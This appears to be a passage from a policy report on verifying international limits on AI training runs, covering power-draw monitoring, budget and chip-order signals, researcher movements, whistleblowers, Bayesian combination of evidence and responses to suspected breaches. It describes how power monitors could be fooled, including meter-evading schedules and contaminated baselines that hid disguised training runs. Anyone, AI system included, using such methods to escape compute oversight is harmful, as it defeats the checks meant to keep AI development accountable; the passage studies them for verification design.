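Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an operator could add before total energy use became suspicious. For Nvidia's A100 chip, the worst-case bound is 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage. A schedule designed to evade the meter could hide at least 0.41 times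 that capacity. Under the tightest restrictions considered, including rerunning the declared work, the bound falls to 0.059. In an enclave of 8,000 chips, that would still be about 470 chips' worth of hidden capacity, and 80 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

### Budgets, orders and suppliers

Spending can reveal growth before construction starts. Legislators and auditors with clearances see classified budgets, and outsiders sometimes learn about them from leaks, as with the $9 billion request by American intelligence agencies. A state planning a shift could justify its spending with the same claim of a shortage of chips for inference. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, adding 12 megawatts to an enclave would cost about $460 million. That is a twentieth of the request and could go unnoticed in a large agency's budget.

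In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare those reports with customs records. A surge in chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need would be suspicious. As a precedent, they cite a bank's report to American authorities that helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Such reports should work better against front companies than against a defence ministry that buys openly.

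Manufacturers know more than banks because they see the exact parts in each order. American officials already check some foreign buyers of defence equipment before and after shipment through the Blue Lantern programme, and an inspectorate could do the same for chips. The most useful orders to watch might be those for fast network switches. If an agreement allowed only small groups of chips with slow links between them, an enclave would have little legitimate use for switches that join thousands of chips into one training cluster. Total spending on chips or cooling is less informative because inference also needs both.

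A state can avoid some of this scrutiny by making its own chips, using old ones or buying through a civilian company, though the last option would leave a gap in that company's declared inventory.

### Researchers who change jobs or stop publishing

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. The Nuclear Museum says he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who became scientific director of the Soviet project. The army released Flyorov in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

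Flyorov was right, but the silence he noticed could have occurred without a bomb project. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes physicists who tried in the spring of 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project began, to restrict publication on chain reactions because they feared what others might do with the results. Stalin also did not act on the missing articles alone. An archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov attributes the decision to start a small programme in 1942–43 to pressure from Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports on the British and American work. Flyorov's inference is also famous because it was correct, and nobody keeps a list of similar gaps in publication that meant nothing.

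A halt in publishing would be weaker evidence now than it was in nuclear physics, because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. Nuclear physicists in the 1930s published quickly and openly, so a sudden stop was surprising. Job changes may be more useful evidence. Colleagues, recruiters and foreign intelligence officers could notice if dozens of specialists in very large training runs got security clearances in the same few months. A few engineers with new clearances would mean little, because companies need cleared staff to run finished models on classified networks.

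Only two of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include monitoring where researchers work. This monitoring is cheap but intrusive, and a government could use the information to recruit or threaten the researchers. Researchers' moves will also become a weaker sign as AI systems do more of the research.

### Military systems that are too capable

A rival might discover a forbidden model through its results. For example, an army's software could start to plan operations or find flaws in computer systems better than any model the state had declared. Opposing forces, cyber defenders and allies who shared the software would be most likely to notice. This sign reflects what a finished system can do, which is close to what the agreement is meant to limit.

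Unexpected capability is poor evidence of how developers produced a system. They might have fine-tuned a permitted model on excellent secret data, let it compute for longer before answering, given it better tools, or stolen a rival's weights. Some models trained within 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, so surprising ability does not require an unusually large training run. A state could also hold back its best system until it needed to use it. Unexpected capability is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it would usually appear too late to stop the training run.

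### People who know what the chips are for

The operators of an enclave know whether they are running a model or training one. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but doubt that inspectors could use power readings to identify the kind of work being done if a determined state tried to hide it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. They say these need little new technology, but that it is unclear how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

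A secret project is much more likely to be reported if more people work on it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 39% with 50 people and 87% with 200. The chance would probably be lower in real projects, because security agencies select people for loyalty, and colleagues who believe their country needs the work will tend to stay silent together.

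Rewards could encourage whistleblowers. American securities law gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people who reported misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But those informants were reporting a company to their own government, while a technician at an enclave would be reporting their government to foreigners. In the United States, giving national defence information to a foreign government can bring a life sentence, and the legal protections for intelligence employees cover complaints to inspectors general and Congress, not to an international inspectorate. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear site in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

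An agreement could require every party to change its secrecy laws so that employees may report breaches of the training limit, and only those, to one named office. Baker and colleagues also have in mind narrow, non-public reports. The employee would not need to reveal the data, the model's purpose or the site's security. Intelligence agencies would still object that someone might say too much, and a technician might reasonably doubt that the new law would protect them after the government fell out with the inspectorate.

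Regular interviews would reduce the need for employees to come forward on their own. Wasil and colleagues recommend meeting employees in person, since a state could block other ways of contacting inspectors. If inspectors interviewed everyone, or picked names at random, a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. They could ask each person the same few questions about job sizes and compare the answers. A state could coach its staff, but keeping many people's false accounts consistent in detail is harder than keeping inspectors out of one building.

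National intelligence agencies can look for the same information without permission, by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages or breaking into networks. Their evidence could be the most direct, such as an order to begin a forbidden run. It is also the hardest to use in public, because showing it might expose the source, so other governments have to take it partly on trust. They have reason to be careful, because in 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons programmes to the United Nations Security Council, and after the invasion its own investigators found that the programmes no longer existed.

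### Combining two signs

Suppose a state's rivals have seen an enclave expand and want to know whether it is hiding restricted training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 of 1,000 expansions (5%) hide a shift. Observers see a large new cooling plant and substation in 80% of the shifts and 30% of the ordinary expansions, which is 40 shifts and 285 ordinary expansions. An expansion with this sign therefore has a 40 in 325 chance of hiding a shift, or about 12%.

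Now suppose the observers also learn that a group of experts in large training runs has moved to the agency that owns the enclave. This happens in 50% of shifts and 5% of ordinary expansions, whether or not there is a new cooling plant. About 20 shifts and 14 ordinary expansions remain of the 325 cases, so the probability of a shift rises to 58%. The move raises the probability more than the cooling plant does because such moves are ten times as common in shifts as in ordinary expansions, while new cooling plants are less than three times as common.

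| Assumptions | After construction | After both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12% | 58% |
| Large plants appear in 60% of ordinary expansions | 7% | 41% |
| Observers begin with a probability of 1% | 3% | 21% |
| Observers begin with a probability of 20% | 40% | 87% |
| 25% of ordinary expansions with large plants also attract the experts | 12% | 22% |
| Observers count only construction that breaks a rule on advance notice, seen in 40% of shifts and 5% of ordinary expansions | 30% | 81% |

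Growing demand for classified inference, already visible in the United States, makes the construction of a large cooling plant weaker evidence of a shift, because more ordinary expansions need one. If plants of that size became as common in ordinary expansions as in shifts, seeing one would provide no evidence of a shift.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Two governments could agree about everything they had seen and still end at 21% and 87% because only one trusted the enclave's owner. Signs should also be counted in full only if they are independent. A big expansion for inference might itself attract experts from the same companies, in which case counting both signs in full would overstate the probability of a shift. Several newspaper reports that rely on one unnamed official should count as one sign.

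Construction would be more informative if each state recorded a baseline of its enclaves' power supply, cooling equipment and floor space before an agreement took effect, so that observers did not mistake old equipment for new. States could then give advance notice of any expansion, with its size, purpose and completion date. This would give observers time to order images before the roof went on. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the foundations may show at that stage how many rows of computers the hall will hold. Unannounced construction would be much more suspicious, since an honest state could easily have explained it. A dishonest state could announce a forbidden project under a false purpose, which is why the example assumes that only 40% of shifts would break the rule.

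Kimpson's experiment also shows that a contaminated baseline can hide training. If someone had included a little training in the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on permitted work. Adding 18 short samples of training to 340 of permitted work completely hid one kind of disguised run. A state could similarly distort the baseline for buildings by expanding its enclaves before the baseline date, so that excess capacity looked normal afterwards. Inspectors can test an electrical monitor by running a known training job to see if it reacts, but no equally simple test exists for a building, so they would need older images and purchase records.

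### Acting on an ambiguous finding

Even a 58% probability of a breach leaves a 42% chance that the accused state is innocent. Whether 58% is enough to act on depends on the response. If ending an agreement by mistake would do twice as much harm as failing to answer a real breach, a government should end it only when the probability of a breach exceeds two-thirds. Asking a question by mistake does far less harm, so a 12% probability could easily justify asking.

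The Soviet Union and the United States handled a similar ambiguity in the 1970s. American satellites showed new silos in Soviet missile fields. If the silos were for missiles, they would have broken a limit on launchers. The United States raised the matter in a private commission the two countries had set up for such questions. Soviet officials replied that the silos were launch-control centres, and the United States accepted this after further discussion and study of its intelligence. Collecting the evidence that settled the question took several years.

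An AI agreement would need a shorter deadline. A state asked about a new cooling plant could provide equipment lists and electricity records, or let inspectors visit the hall before it opened. Useful questions are easy for an honest host to answer and hard for a dishonest one. A request to see where 5,000 particular chips are now would meet that standard, but "Are you training a forbidden model?" would not. The deadline could depend on the enclave's declared capacity. An enclave with 8,000 H100-equivalents would take a year to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a month of questions would use up a twelfth of the available time. An enclave with 500,000 could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in that month.

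If the answers were unsatisfactory, the other parties could demand an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a similar right, which no state has yet used. Finding more chips than the state had declared would be strong evidence of a breach, but a correct count would be only weak evidence that the declared chips had not been used for a restricted run. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refused to cooperate, the parties could presume a violation or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option seems safer for enclaves, because the other parties could respond to the refusal without claiming to know what was inside.

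They could also resume their own training. That would keep them from falling behind if the suspicion was right, but it would restart the race for no reason if it was wrong. They could also take smaller, reversible steps, such as postponing the next reduction in their own enclaves' capacity, suspending chip exports to the suspected state, or preparing a training run without starting it. The right choice also depends on how much a cheater could gain in the meantime. In Plan A, where a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents needs more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, the others could investigate for months before responding. Under a complete halt, with the same number of chips in an enclave, they might have to choose a response while the probability was still close to 58%.
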